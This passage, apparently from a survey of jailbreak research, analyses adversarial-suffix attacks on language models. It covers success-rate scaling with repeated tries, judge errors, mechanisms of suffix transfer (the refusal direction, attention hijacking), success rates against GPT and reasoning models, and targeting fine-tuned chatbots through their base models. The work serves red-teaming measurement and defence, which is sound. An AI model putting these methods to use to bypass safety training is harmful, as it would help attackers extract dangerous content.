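Treating each request's observed success rate as its true p_i is the crudest way to extrapolate. It gives a p_i of zero to every request that failed on all recorded tries, which implies that those requests would never succeed. But a request with a true success rate of 0.5% has a 61% chance of failing 100 times in a row and less than a 1% chance of failing 1,000 times in a row.

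Feng and colleagues instead assume that the values of p_i follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions between 0 and 1 with two parameters, a and b, and a mean of a/(a + b). Averaging over this distribution gives

ASR@N = 1 − B(a, b + N) / B(a, b),

where B is the Beta function. If a = 2, the ratio simplifies to b(b + 1) / [(b + N)(b + N + 1)]. With b = 30, the formula then gives 55%, 70%, 78%, 86%, 92% and 95% for SALSA's 15 to 100 tries. This follows the figures in the table more closely than a constant p of 4%, although it falls short of the 98.6% average from the repeat runs.

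For large N, the share of requests that survive shrinks in proportion to N^(−a). The parameter a describes the hardest requests: the smaller it is, the more requests have a success rate near zero, and the less an attacker gains from extra tries. (Feng and colleagues state the reverse in one passage, but their formula implies this.) Their most accurate method starts from the measured ASR@n and uses the distribution only to extrapolate from there:

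ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n) · (n/N)^a.

For example, if 40% of requests survive 100 tries and a is 0.3, about 20% will survive 1,000.

Feng and colleagues tested this on 159 HarmBench requests with two target models, two judges and three attacks: suffixes generated by ADV-LLM, random changes to the request's spelling, and rewriting of the request. From 100 tries per request, they predicted ASR@1000 with an average error of 1.7 percentage points, compared with 12 for the crude method. Their largest error was six points. For ADV-LLM on GPT-4.1-mini, with the HarmBench classifier as judge, they predicted 74.3% and measured 75.2%, while the crude method gave 63.4%.

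They also found that the number of tries can reverse the ranking of two attacks. On GPT-4.1-mini, ADV-LLM did better than random spelling changes with one try, but worse with 15. Between 200 and 1,000 tries, the share of requests that had not succeeded fell only from 33% to 25% with ADV-LLM, but from 17% to 7% with the spelling changes. So a success rate measured at one number of tries cannot show which of two attacks is stronger in general.

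The Beta model does not suit every attack. In *Depth, Not Breadth*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) fitted a version of it to 100 tries at each of 100 requests on three defended open models. Many requests never succeeded, so they added a separate group with a success probability of exactly zero. The fitted curves gave success rates of 55%, 19% and 9% at 100 tries, but the measured rates were 67%, 22% and 15%. Even the projections for 1,000 tries were slightly below the rates measured at 100. They attribute this to the distribution of their data, in which some requests succeeded on nearly every try and many others only rarely.

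The fitting method may have contributed to this failure. Zhang and colleagues chose the parameters by matching summary statistics, whereas Feng and colleagues used maximum likelihood, which takes into account the full record of successes for each request. The formula that starts from ASR@n also always matches the measured value at n, though it may still be wrong for more than n attempts.

Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, disputes the power law, finding that success rates are roughly log-normally distributed across requests. This implies fewer near-impossible requests than the Beta distribution does, so the surviving share falls faster than any fixed power of N. Biroli fitted both distributions to attacks with up to 100 variants of each request and checked their predictions against attacks with up to 10,000. On two Qwen2.5 models, the log-normal predictions of the surviving share were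 typically off by a factor of about 1.2, while the Beta predictions were off by factors of 1.7 and 2.

Biroli's model needs far more data, though. The fit used 300 responses to each of 100 variants, or 30,000 responses per request. Most of the variants came from adding noise to the language model's internal representation of the prompt. Biroli expects the results to hold for any attack that varies each try independently, but tested only this noise and character changes. The disagreement between the two methods matters little for few-attempt attacks on the smaller Qwen model, where both were about equally accurate up to roughly 300 tries. On the larger one, their predictions diverged within a few hundred tries.

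With enough attempts, the size of the benchmark also affects the curve. Once only the hardest request remains unbroken, the share of requests that still resist depends on that request alone and falls exponentially. Other researchers had reported a change from a power law to exponential decline, which Biroli attributes to the limited number of test requests. The change came earlier when Biroli used fewer requests.

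### How judge errors accumulate

An attack counts as a success under ASR@N if the judge marks any of the N responses as harmful, even if the judge is wrong. Suppose a chatbot gives only harmless responses and the judge wrongly flags 1% of them. If the errors are independent, the reported ASR@100 is 63% and the reported ASR@200 is 87%, though no attack succeeded. To keep the false success rate below 5% over 100 attempts, the judge could wrongly flag only about one harmless response in 2,000.

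Missing a harmful response matters less when a request has produced several of them. If a judge misses 20% of harmful responses and its errors are independent, it has a 0.03% chance of missing all five harmful responses to a request. A larger N therefore tends to push the reported ASR above the true one.

Biroli's human check shows how much real judges can differ. On the same responses, the classifier Granite Guardian flagged 4.4% as unsafe and the HarmBench classifier 0.3%. Blinded human reviewers judged 14% of the Qwen2.5-3B responses flagged by Granite to be harmful, compared with 79% of those flagged by the HarmBench classifier. Granite therefore raised false alarms on roughly 3.8% of all responses, and the HarmBench classifier on roughly 0.06%. If false alarms were independent and equally likely on every request, they alone would produce an ASR@100 of 98% with Granite and 6% with the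 HarmBench classifier. They probably cluster on certain requests, which would reduce the effect.

The stricter judge may still miss harmful responses. In the same check, 3% of the responses that neither judge had flagged were harmful, with a confidence interval from 1% to 9%. If 3% is correct, both judges missed more harmful responses than Granite correctly flagged, which was only about 0.6% of all responses.

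Researchers can reduce false alarms by requiring two judges to agree, which lowered AmpleGCG's success rate with 100 tries from 93% to 81%. If two judges each wrongly flagged 1% of harmless responses and their errors were independent, both would flag only one harmless response in 10,000, and the false ASR@100 would be 1%. But judges can make the same mistakes. In Biroli's check, 88% of the responses that both judges flagged were harmful, only somewhat more than the 79% for the HarmBench classifier alone.

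Zhang and colleagues had two judges score the same 310,000 responses. One was a language model that judged whether each response carried out the harmful task, and the other was WildGuard, a classifier for harmful content or intent. The judges agreed on 87.6% of responses, but most responses were clear failures, which are easy to agree on. The median Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.41, where 1 is perfect agreement. WildGuard often flagged responses that merely repeated the harmful request.

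Repeated tries can either magnify or hide a disagreement between judges. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tests on a defended model, the language-model judge counted 1.9% of responses as successes and WildGuard counted 18%. With 100 tries per request, they counted 41% and 99% of requests as successes. In a test without a defence, the judges counted 50% and 70% of responses as successes, but 95% and 99% of requests. When success is common, nearly every request gets at least one response that both judges accept.

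SALSA's success rate on MaliciousInstruct depends on the judge. With 100 tries on Llama-2-13b-chat, Rajput and Subramanyam measured 97% with the HarmBench classifier and 85% with gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, an open model from OpenAI that checks text against a written policy. Weak-to-Strong, an attack that uses a small unsafe model to steer the target's token probabilities, had a much wider gap, scoring 65% and 28%. Rajput and Subramanyam conclude that SALSA's successes are unambiguously harmful, while many of Weak-to-Strong's are borderline.

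But SALSA had 100 chances to satisfy the stricter judge. If its tries were independent and the requests equally difficult, success rates of 97% under the HarmBench classifier and 85% under the stricter judge would mean that they accepted about 3.5% and 1.9% of individual responses. The stricter judge would then have accepted about half as many responses as the classifier, a ratio not far from Weak-to-Strong's. The narrow gap after 100 tries is therefore weak evidence of how clear-cut SALSA's individual responses were.

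HarmBench's classifier was the more lenient judge in this test but the stricter one in Biroli's. A judge's relative strictness depends on the other judge and on the responses they score, so no fixed correction can convert one judge's attack success rate into another's.

### How harmful the counted responses are

SALSA and AmpleGCG-Plus both jailbroke Mistral-7B on every request with 100 tries, so the ASR could not distinguish them. Rajput and Subramanyam therefore asked four researchers to rate 40 responses from 1 to 5. They chose 20 AdvBench requests at random and took one response to each request from each generator. The automatic judge had already counted all 40 responses as successes.

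| | SALSA | AmpleGCG-Plus | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance to the request | 4.62 | 3.62 | 1.00 |
| Harmfulness | 4.26 | 3.79 | 0.47 |
| Fluency | 4.26 | 3.65 | 0.61 |

Harmfulness shows the narrowest gap, although Rajput and Subramanyam describe it as the widest. The clearest difference is that SALSA's responses stayed closer to the request. On the harmfulness scale, 3 means meaningful information that lacks detail and 4 means detailed, potentially usable information, so both averages are near the point where a response becomes practically useful.

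Each generator's 80 ratings on each scale cover only 20 responses, and a different random sample might have narrowed the gaps. Rajput and Subramanyam don't report whether they hid from the raters which generator produced each response. The four raters agreed least on the harmfulness of AmpleGCG-Plus's responses, where precision matters most to the comparison. Every response had already passed the automatic judge, so the ratings don't measure how often either generator succeeds.

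Some of the successes that Rajput and Subramanyam print as examples contain little harmful information. Asked about identity fraud, the model lists common types of online scam. Asked to write a program that gets around security measures, it produces a few lines of code that store words copied from the suffix and label them as security measures. Both responses may be failures of the model's safety training, but they would not help an attacker much.

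### Comparing two success rates

Two success rates can differ because they measure different things or because one of them is a poor measurement, a distinction that *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) credits to Chouldechova and colleagues. ASR@1 and ASR@100 measure different things, even with a perfect judge. Two ASR@100 values measure the same thing only if the requests, the target's settings and the definition of success also match. Even then, the comparison is unreliable if the judge makes more mistakes on one attack than on the other.

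Nguyen and colleagues ran eight attacks on Llama-2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B, using the same 50 AdvBench requests, and evaluated the results in three ways. The first counts any response without a stock refusal phrase as a success. The second uses a classifier trained on human preferences between pairs of responses. In the third, Qwen3-30B applies the StrongREJECT scoring instructions. It labels each response as a refusal or not and rates how specific (s) and convincing (c) the response is, each from 1 to 5. A refusal scores 0, and any other response scores (s + c − 2)/8. They count a score above 0.5 as a success, so ratings of 4 and 3 pass but two ratings of 3 do not.

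The table gives averages over the three models for four of the attacks and for the unchanged requests.

| Input | No refusal phrase | Trained classifier | Qwen3 with StrongREJECT criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into little-used languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| GCG suffix | 66.0% | 21.3% | 26.7% |
| Fictional scenario | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasive rewording | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
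| Unchanged request | 12.7% | 1.3% | 8.0% |

The translation attack ranked first of the eight attacks when judged by refusal phrases or by the classifier, but last when judged by Qwen3. When Nguyen and colleagues read Vicuna's final responses, they found that 31 of 50 only translated the request back into English, which neither refuses the request nor answers it. GCG and the fictional scenario tied on refusal phrases, but GCG did better according to the classifier and the scenario did better according to Qwen3. Nguyen and colleagues did not check Qwen3's judgments against human labels, so the last column may not show the true success rate.

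In the main test on Vicuna, an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request could produce up to 25 responses, while the fictional scenario could produce only one. The rewriting attack led by 32 percentage points under Qwen3's scoring. When both could produce at most five responses, the fictional scenario led by 50 points. This change also reduced the rewriting attack from five separate searches to one, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal.

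An ASR measured over many tries also needs a no-attack baseline. Nguyen and colleagues sent each of the 50 requests, unchanged, to Llama-2-7B-Chat 100 times at a common default randomness setting. In the main test, neither the refusal-phrase check nor Qwen3 had counted any successes on these plain requests. Over 100 repetitions, the phrase check counted at least one success for every request, and Qwen3 did so for half of them.

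Some of those successes were probably false, because the responses included incoherent and unrelated text. If Qwen3 scored all 100 responses to each request, a false-alarm rate of 0.7% per response would produce the 50% success rate. Rajput and Subramanyam compare SALSA with other attacks and with its own training suffixes, but not with 100 plain repetitions. SALSA's success rate of about 5% per try is well above 0.7%, so its suffixes very likely helped, but part of its 96% overall success rate could come from repetition alone.

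Technical failures can distort a comparison too. Zhang and colleagues warn that the HarmBench evaluation software records a response as safe when the request to the judge fails, for example because the researcher has used up a quota. This lowers the ASR without producing an error message. They therefore checked that each test had the full number of verdicts before reporting it.

More tries per request do not make up for a small number of requests. Rajput and Subramanyam used SALSA to collect up to 10,000 responses from GPT-4o, but from only 100 requests, so the 95% confidence interval for the attack success rate of 45% runs from 36% to 55%. Their five repeat runs on Llama-2-13b-chat had a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points, but all five used the same requests, so this figure excludes the uncertainty from the choice of requests.

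These points allow a rough comparison of AmpleGCG and GASP. On average, 11 of AmpleGCG's 200 suffixes worked on each request it broke. By the formula for recorded tries, ten suffixes chosen at random from the 200 would break at most about 44% of requests, and fewer if the successes were unevenly spread across requests. GASP's result with ten tries was 31% or 64%, depending on the judge. Most of the gap between AmpleGCG's 99% and GASP's 31% therefore comes from the number of tries. The rest could easily come from the judges or the requests, which differed between the two studies.

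## Why suffixes transfer between general-purpose models, and how often

GCG needs a model's weights, so anyone using it against a closed chatbot has to find suffixes on open models and hope that some also work on the closed one. Researchers have reported very different transfer rates and have studied the internals of small open models to learn why suffixes transfer.

### New requests and new models

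*Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (Ball, Hasrati and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of transfer. In intra-model transfer, a suffix optimised for one request also works on other requests to the same model. In inter-model transfer, a suffix works on a model other than the one it was optimised on, whether or not the request is new. An attack on GPT-4o using suffixes optimised on Llama-2 usually relies on both.

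Intra-model transfer varies widely between models. In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov and colleagues found that a GCG suffix optimised for a single request worked on an average of 35% of requests to Qwen2.5-1.5B, 11% to Gemma-2-2B and 2% to Llama-3.1-8B. The strongest of their 1,200 Gemma suffixes worked on 20% to 60% of requests.

Researchers had generally assumed that a universal suffix has to be optimised on many requests together. Huang, Shah and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Stronger Universal and Transferable Attacks by Suppressing Refusals* by optimising one suffix for each of 50 AdvBench requests and then trying every suffix on all 50. On Llama-2, the suffixes broke 34% of the requests they were made for, but the best single suffix broke 88% of the whole set. On Llama-3, the suffixes broke 2% of their own requests and the best one broke 18%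 of the set. Even the average suffix had a higher success rate across all 50 requests than the suffixes had on their own requests.

Huang and colleagues suggest three reasons. First, GCG stops far from the best possible suffix, so its results depend heavily on luck, and ten reruns with different random seeds gave suffixes of very different strength. Second, some requests consistently produced stronger suffixes than others. Third, the usual loss may be a poor guide for certain requests, so that optimising for a different request works better. The 88% is somewhat inflated, because the researchers picked the best of 50 suffixes on the same requests they used to score it. Fewer than 10% of the suffixes were broadly universal.

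### The refusal direction

As a model reads a text, it represents each token at each layer as a long vector of numbers, called an activation. Arditi and colleagues showed in 2024 that refusal depends largely on a single direction among these vectors. To find it, researchers record the activation at the last token of many harmful and many harmless requests, and subtract one average from the other:

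v = mean(a for harmful requests) − mean(a for harmless requests).

Adding v to the activations of a harmless request makes the model refuse it, and removing v from the activations of a harmful request makes the model more likely to answer. Researchers use the layer where these changes affect the model's behaviour most.

Ball and colleagues use this direction to define three quantities. Let a be the activation at the end of a harmful request, and a′ the activation at the same point when a suffix follows the request.

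- **Refusal connectivity** is the dot product a · v. It measures how strongly the request alone activates the refusal direction.
- **Suffix push** is a · v − a′ · v, the amount by which the suffix reduces that activation.
- **Orthogonal shift** is the size of the change from a to a′ in all directions at right angles to v.

For example, suppose activations have two coordinates and v is a unit vector along the first. A request has the activation (4, 1), and adding a suffix changes it to (1, 3). The refusal connectivity is 4, the suffix push is 3 and the orthogonal shift is 2.

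For each of four open models, Ball and colleagues ran GCG 100 times, with different random seeds, on each of the 100 JailbreakBench requests. This produced 10,000 suffixes per model. They tried each suffix on the 99 requests it was not optimised for, which made 990,000 combinations per model. A language model judged the responses, and a research assistant checked 2,000 of its verdicts and agreed with 98.65% of them.

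They then fitted a logistic regression that uses the three quantities and the product of each pair to predict whether a suffix breaks a request. It also gives each request and each suffix its own baseline, since some requests are easy to break and some suffixes are strong for reasons the three quantities don't capture.

| | Qwen2.5-3B | Vicuna-13B | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
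| Refusal connectivity | −1.29 | −4.85 | −1.38 | −0.18 (not significant) |
| Suffix push | 3.05 | 3.45 | 3.61 | 1.06 |
| Orthogonal shift | 0.29 | −0.78 | −0.28 | 0.53 |
| Marginal R² | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.19 |

Each coefficient is the change in the log-odds of success when a quantity rises by one standard deviation and the other two are at their averages. A coefficient of 3.05 multiplies the odds by about 21, enough to raise a 1% chance of success to 18%. A coefficient of 1.06 multiplies them by about 3. Marginal R² is the share of the variation that the measured quantities explain without the baselines.

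Suffix push was the strongest predictor on every model except Vicuna, where refusal connectivity mattered more. The regression includes the requests that Vicuna answers without any suffix, which may explain part of the difference. Orthogonal shift had a smaller effect, which was positive on two models and negative on the other two, but positive on all four when Ball and colleagues tested it alone. Suffixes that push hard against refusal probably tend to move the activation in other directions too.

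The evidence on refusal connectivity is weaker than it appears in the table. On its own, connectivity predicted success only on Vicuna. In the joint regression, connectivity minus suffix push equals, by definition, a′ · v, the activation of the refusal direction once the suffix is in place. If only this final value mattered, the regression would still give connectivity a negative coefficient and push a positive one. The results therefore don't show that a request's starting point has an independent effect.

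Similarity in meaning between two requests explained very little about whether the same suffix worked on both. Ball and colleagues measured this similarity in two ways, using the model's own activations and a separate model that represents the meaning of sentences. Similar requests were slightly more likely to be broken by the same suffix, but the marginal R² ranged only from 0.000 to 0.048. Most of the explained variation came from some requests being easier to break and some suffixes being stronger.

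Suffix push is also of little use for forecasting an attack on a closed chatbot. Measuring it requires the target's activations with the suffix in place, just before the model starts to answer, and someone who can get those has the weights and could run the model instead.

### Changing the refusal direction on purpose

A correlation between suffix push and success could have some other cause, so Ball and colleagues also tried interventions. They had Vicuna reword each request ten times. Versions that activated the refusal direction less were easier to jailbreak, but the correlations were only −0.08 on Qwen and −0.18 on Llama-3.2, so the change in activation explained about 1% and 3% of the variation. Some rewordings also placed the request in a hypothetical scenario, which could affect the answer in other ways.

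Adding a term to the GCG loss that rewards a larger push raised the share of request–suffix combinations that succeeded on Llama-3.2 from 1.38% to 2.14%. A similar term for orthogonal shift raised it from 1.45% to 2.65%, or from 29 to 53 successes in 2,000. Both results are the best of six settings, chosen after the fact, and the strongest settings made the attack less successful than it was with no extra term. At success rates this low, even a few failures that the judge wrongly counted as successes could matter.

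Huang and colleagues obtained a much larger effect with the same idea. Their method, IRIS, takes an existing search and adds a penalty to its loss for activation along the refusal direction. When they optimised a suffix for each request on Llama-3, IRIS raised GCG's success rate from 2% to 58%. They also changed the target answer, replacing the stock affirmative opening with what the model itself writes when its refusal direction is suppressed. With the stock opening, the rate was still about 50%, so most of the gain came from the penalty. These rates are for suffixes tried on the requests they were optimised for, while Ball and colleagues' 2% is an average over pairs of suffixes and requests, most of them mismatched. The models also differed, so it is hard to say how much of the gap between the two results is due to the design of the term added to the loss.

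### Attention at the end of the prompt

A chatbot's software adds a few formatting tokens after the user's message to mark where the answer should start. The model uses its activations at these tokens to begin its answer. Those activations depend on the request and the suffix through attention, the mechanism that carries information from earlier tokens to later ones.

Ben-Tov and colleagues took 1,000 successful jailbreaks of Gemma-2 and blocked the attention from the suffix to the last positions, and almost all of the jailbreaks then failed. Blocking attention from the suffix to other parts of the text only occasionally stopped them. With the attention to the last positions blocked, the attacks failed even when the researchers forced the answer to begin with an affirmative word, so the suffix does more than produce that word. When they supplied a whole affirmative opening, blocking still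 stopped more than 60% of the attacks for most suffixes.

They also tested the reverse. For each of 300 requests, they paired a failed attack with a successful one and copied the attention output at the last few positions before the answer from the successful attack into the failed one. In most cases, the failed attack then succeeded. The jailbreak therefore depends mainly on those positions.

To measure a suffix's influence there, let Y be the vector that attention adds at the final position in some layer. It is a sum of contributions Y_i, one for each earlier token i. The suffix's dominance is

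D = (Σ Y_i over the suffix tokens) · Y / |Y|².

The values of dominance (D) for all parts of the prompt add up to 1. GCG suffixes had about one and a half times the dominance of other added text, including handwritten jailbreaks, while the request itself contributed very little. Ben-Tov and colleagues call this hijacking.

Suffixes that hijacked the model more strongly tended to work on more requests. Across 350 suffixes, the rank correlation between dominance and the share of requests a suffix worked on was 0.55 in the layer where it was highest. The relationship also held when dominance was measured only in attempts that ended in refusal, so it is not just a by-product of success. But a correlation of 0.55 leaves most of the differences between suffixes unexplained.

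Two interventions by Ben-Tov and colleagues also support this account. First, they added a term to the GCG loss that rewards attention from the suffix to the last positions. This raised a suffix's average success rate across requests from 11% to 21% on Gemma-2, from 2% to 9% on Llama-3.1, and from 35% to 39% on Qwen2.5, where the gain was not much larger than the margin of error. Second, they weakened the strongest 1% of attention links from the user's text to those positions. On a set of prompts of which 60% had worked, the success rate fell to 9% on Gemma-2, 16% on Qwen2.5 and 24% on Llama-3.1. Scores on two tests of general ability fell by about two points or less. They did not optimise new suffixes against the modified model, which an attacker who knew of the change could do.

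### How far the two accounts agree

Both accounts concern the activations just before the answer, and they could describe two stages of one process. If the suffix supplies most of the information that reaches the last positions, little of the harmful request gets through, so the request activates the refusal direction less. Ben-Tov and colleagues propose this reading, and describe the request's loss of influence as a more direct view of the shift away from harmfulness that others had reported. They leave open how hijacking relates to particular directions, because their score measures the size of the suffix's contribution but not its direction, while Ball and colleagues measured the direction but not the attention.

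Some evidence suggests that the shared mechanism extends beyond suffixes. In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Rimsky (2024) extracted a vector from the activations of one class of jailbreak and used it to make other classes less effective. They conclude that different jailbreaks may work in similar ways inside a model.

The attention results come from tests within one model at a time, so they explain transfer to new requests. Ben-Tov and colleagues did not test whether the suffixes that hijack attention most strongly on Gemma-2 are also the ones that work on other models. Researchers have found it easier to connect the refusal direction with transfer between models.

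### From one open model to another

Ball and colleagues tested suffixes from Llama-3.2 on Qwen2.5 and suffixes from Qwen2.5 on Llama-3.2. The suffixes from Llama-3.2, the harder model to break, worked better. From Llama-3.2 to Qwen2.5, success again rose with suffix push and fell with refusal connectivity. In the other direction, there were too few successes to detect any significant effect in the regression.

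A suffix that overcomes strong refusal training may be more than strong enough to jailbreak a model with weaker training, though this is a guess based on a single pair of models. Huang and colleagues' results partly fit it. Their ordinary GCG suffixes, optimised on Llama-3, worked for 2% of requests on Llama-3 itself, 12% on Vicuna and 44% on one version of Mistral-7B, but none on Llama-2. Mistral might have answered some of that 44% without a suffix.

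Meade, Patel and Reddy (2025), in *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*, dispute that GCG suffixes transfer reliably. They optimised suffixes on the same combinations of Vicuna and Guanaco models that Zou and colleagues had used, and tested them on 13 open models. They subtracted the success rate without a suffix, so as not to count requests that a model answers anyway. Six of the 13 models, from the Llama-2, Gemma and Starling families, were trained for safety through preference optimisation, which rewards preferred answers over rejected ones. On all six, the average gain from the suffixes was close to zero.

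The other seven models had learned to refuse only by imitating example answers. Suffixes transferred to several of these, such as MPT-7B and Koala-7B, but OpenChat-3.5 resisted them. Two other attacks gave equally uneven results. Suffixes also failed to transfer in either direction between two preference-trained models, the 7-billion-parameter and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama-2 chat. Even suffixes optimised directly on the larger version raised the success rate by only 4 points.

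Meade and colleagues repeated part of the original experiment, using its scoring method, and got similar transfer rates for Vicuna, Guanaco and MPT. They conclude that the original results were sound but covered too few kinds of model.

SALSA succeeded 96% of the time on Llama-2-13b-chat using suffixes from entirely different model families, even though this was one of the six resistant models in Meade and colleagues' tests. But SALSA had 100 tries per request, while Meade and colleagues gave each suffix one. With one try, SALSA's success rate was 5%. Meade and colleagues made 75 attempts on each target per combination of source models (25 requests with three suffixes each), too few to tell a success rate of zero from one of 2% or 3%. A large set of varied suffixes can therefore break a model almost every time even when a single reused suffix rarely works on it.

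Many attempts also help explain why suffixes transferred between open models in Liao and Sun's study. AmpleGCG, trained only on suffixes from Llama-2-7B-Chat, generated suffixes that jailbroke Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B on an average of 72% of requests.

Reused suffixes also transferred poorly in *Jailbreak steering generalization*, a post on whether different jailbreaks share a mechanism. Existing GCG suffixes worked only about 3% of the time on Vicuna-13B. The researchers then added suffixes optimised for each request, which did about as well as other effective jailbreaks.

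A suffix that fails on a new model may still be a useful starting point for finding one that works. In *Advancing Adversarial Suffix Transfer Learning on Aligned Large Language Models*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2024) use suffixes from one model or request to start a search on another. They first optimise for only the first token of the answer, which makes the later search for a particular request easier. The method requires the target's weights, so it does not help against a closed chatbot.

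### Results on closed chatbots

The table shows the main results on three OpenAI models. The 2024 and 2025 tests used 50 AdvBench requests, and the 2026 tests used 100. A dash means the study reports no result.

| Attack and year | Source models | Tries per request | Judge | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AmpleGCG, 2024 | Vicuna and Guanaco | 200 | Four methods, including GPT-4 | 92% | 6% | – |
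| AmpleGCG-Plus, 2024 | Vicuna and Guanaco | 200 | HarmBench classifier and GPT-4 | 96% | 12% | 18% |
| AmpleGCG-Plus, rerun in 2026 | Llama-2-13b-chat | 100 | gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 98% | – | 1% |
| The same, more sources | Vicuna and Guanaco added | 100 | gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | – | – | 22% |
| SALSA, 2026 | Gemma-2, Qwen2.5, Llama-3.1 | 100 | gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 99% | – | 45% |
| GCG, 2025 | Llama-3 | 1 (best suffix of 50) | Llama Guard 2 | 20% | 0% | 2% |
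| IRIS with GCG, 2025 | Llama-3 | 1 (best suffix of 50) | Llama Guard 2 | 86% | 30% | 22% |
| IRIS with AutoDAN, 2025 | Llama-3 | 1 (best suffix of 50) | Llama Guard 2 | 90% | 52% | 76% |

Within each study, GPT-3.5 was much easier to break than its successors. The rows differ in too many ways to justify averaging the columns or using them to rank the attacks.

The number of tries means different things for different attacks. IRIS needs only one try per request because Huang and colleagues had already picked the best of 50 suffixes. If they picked it on the target model, as in their tests on open models, that took up to 50 × 50 = 2,500 queries. AmpleGCG-Plus and SALSA use their 100 or 200 tries on each request without any such selection.

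The target models also changed while keeping the same name. Liao and Sun found that AmpleGCG succeeded on 74% of requests against the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 and 92% against the January 2024 version. Meade and colleagues also tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but drew no firm conclusions because OpenAI may have patched the models against known suffixes and does not disclose its filters or system prompts. A suffix may have failed because of a patch, a filter or a system prompt.

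GCG's results on GPT-4 show how much such differences matter. In 2023, Zou and colleagues reported that their best suffix worked on 34.5% of requests. The following year, Liao and Sun optimised new GCG suffixes on Vicuna and Guanaco and succeeded on 0% of requests with one suffix and 2% with 140. They used different requests and far stricter judges than the original study, which had only looked for refusal phrases. The version of GPT-4 may have differed too. These figures don't show how much each change contributed to the gap.

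Small samples add to the uncertainty. Kumar and colleagues measured success rates on GPT-4o of 18% for AmpleGCG-Plus and 16% for AmpleGCG, a difference of one request out of 50. The 95% confidence interval around the 18% is about 10% to 31%, which includes the 22% from the rerun. Adding an affirmative phrase after the suffix raised the rate on GPT-4 from 12% to 22% but lowered it on GPT-4o-mini from 24% to 22%. AdvPrompter's readable suffixes reached only 4% on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini.

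Huang and colleagues' 76% on GPT-4o comes from the version of IRIS built on AutoDAN, which searches for readable text and reached 56% on its own. The version built on GCG, which produces gibberish suffixes, reached 22%, the same figure reported in an earlier version of the work, *Stronger Universal and Transfer Attacks by Suppressing Refusals* (2024). The penalty on the refusal direction added 20 percentage points to both searches, which is good evidence that the direction matters for transfer between models. The AutoDAN version scored higher because AutoDAN had a higher success rate without the penalty.

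### The choice of source models

Rajput and Subramanyam tested AmpleGCG-Plus on GPT-4o with two sets of training suffixes. When trained on suffixes from Llama-2-13b-chat alone, it succeeded on 1% of requests, and adding suffixes from Vicuna and Guanaco raised this to 22%. The number of tries, the judge and the requests stayed the same, and the gap is far too large to be chance. On GPT-3.5, the Llama-2 suffixes alone were enough for 98%. The origin of the suffixes therefore matters most when the target is hard to break.

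It is less clear which feature of the source models helps. Rajput and Subramanyam credit SALSA's 45% to the use of three model families, since a generator trained on all three should learn their shared weaknesses. But they took about three quarters of SALSA's training suffixes from Gemma-2 alone and did not test other proportions. SALSA's source models are also newer than Llama-2, Vicuna and Guanaco, and may simply resemble GPT-4o more closely. The two attacks also use different types of generator, so the increase from 22% to 45% cannot be attributed to the source models alone.

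Kumar and colleagues selected for transfer more directly, by training on suffixes that had broken all four of their Vicuna and Guanaco models. This filter favours suffixes that exploit a weakness the four share, but the models are closely related in age and training. The team's AmpleGCG-Plus generator for Llama-2-7B-Chat had trouble even with a copy of that model modified to include circuit breakers, a defence that disrupts a model's internal representations of harmful content. It succeeded on none of the 100 test requests, with 200 tries at each. It succeeded on 10 of the 520 requests in all of AdvBench, but these must come from outside the test set, where most requests had been used as training data. Huang and colleagues' IRIS suffixes from Llama-3 did much better against a Llama-3 model with the same type of defence, with success rates of 74% on AdvBench and 25% on HarmBench.

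The newest closed models in these tests are reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Huang and colleagues report that a single IRIS suffix succeeded on 48% of AdvBench requests with OpenAI's o1-preview, 54% with o1-mini, 66% with o3-mini, and 90% with DeepSeek's deepseek-reasoner. These rates probably come from the AutoDAN version, as their main figure for GPT-4o does. On HarmBench, which they did not use to build the suffix, the success rate with o1-mini was 43%, or 71% with 50 suffixes per request. They presented the work in spring 2025, and none of the transfer tests described here includes a closed model released since then.

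## Transfer to fine-tuned and specialised models

The transfer tests so far mostly moved suffixes between models that developers had trained separately. A specialised chatbot is usually much more similar to some public model, because a hospital or software company rarely trains a model from scratch. It usually fine-tunes an open-weight model on its own data and builds a product around it. An attacker who knows the starting model can run GCG on it and send the resulting suffixes to the product. *One Leak Away* names two companies, Replit and Phind, that have said publicly which kind of open model they started from, and cites work that identifies an undisclosed starting model from its answers with over 90% accuracy.

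### What specialisation changes

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on examples from the new domain. A developer can update all the weights or train an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to the original ones, which stay fixed. Either way, the model keeps most of what it had learned, including whatever weakness the suffix exploits. But GCG chooses every token to suit one exact set of weights, so even a small change could break a suffix that only just worked. Fine-tuning can also help the attacker by weakening the model's tendency to refuse.

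Ben-Tov and colleagues found that jailbreak suffixes act mainly on the last few positions before the answer. The operator's system prompt comes before the user's message, far from those positions, so it may not weaken the effect. A system prompt that restates the model's limits adds a reason for it to refuse, while one that tells it to discuss drug doses frankly may make it less likely to refuse.

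Many specialised chatbots also retrieve documents. The software searches a collection using the user's message and inserts the passages it finds into the prompt. If it puts them after the message, the suffix no longer comes right before the answer and may have less effect. A gibberish suffix may also disrupt the search and bring back irrelevant passages. But a retrieved dosage table could make a harmful answer more accurate than what the model would have written without it.

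Filters run outside the model, so a suffix optimised only against the model does not help a prompt get past them. A specialist operator's filter may cover only the risks of its own field, like the charity's in the earlier example, and may have to allow ordinary professional language that a general-purpose filter would flag.

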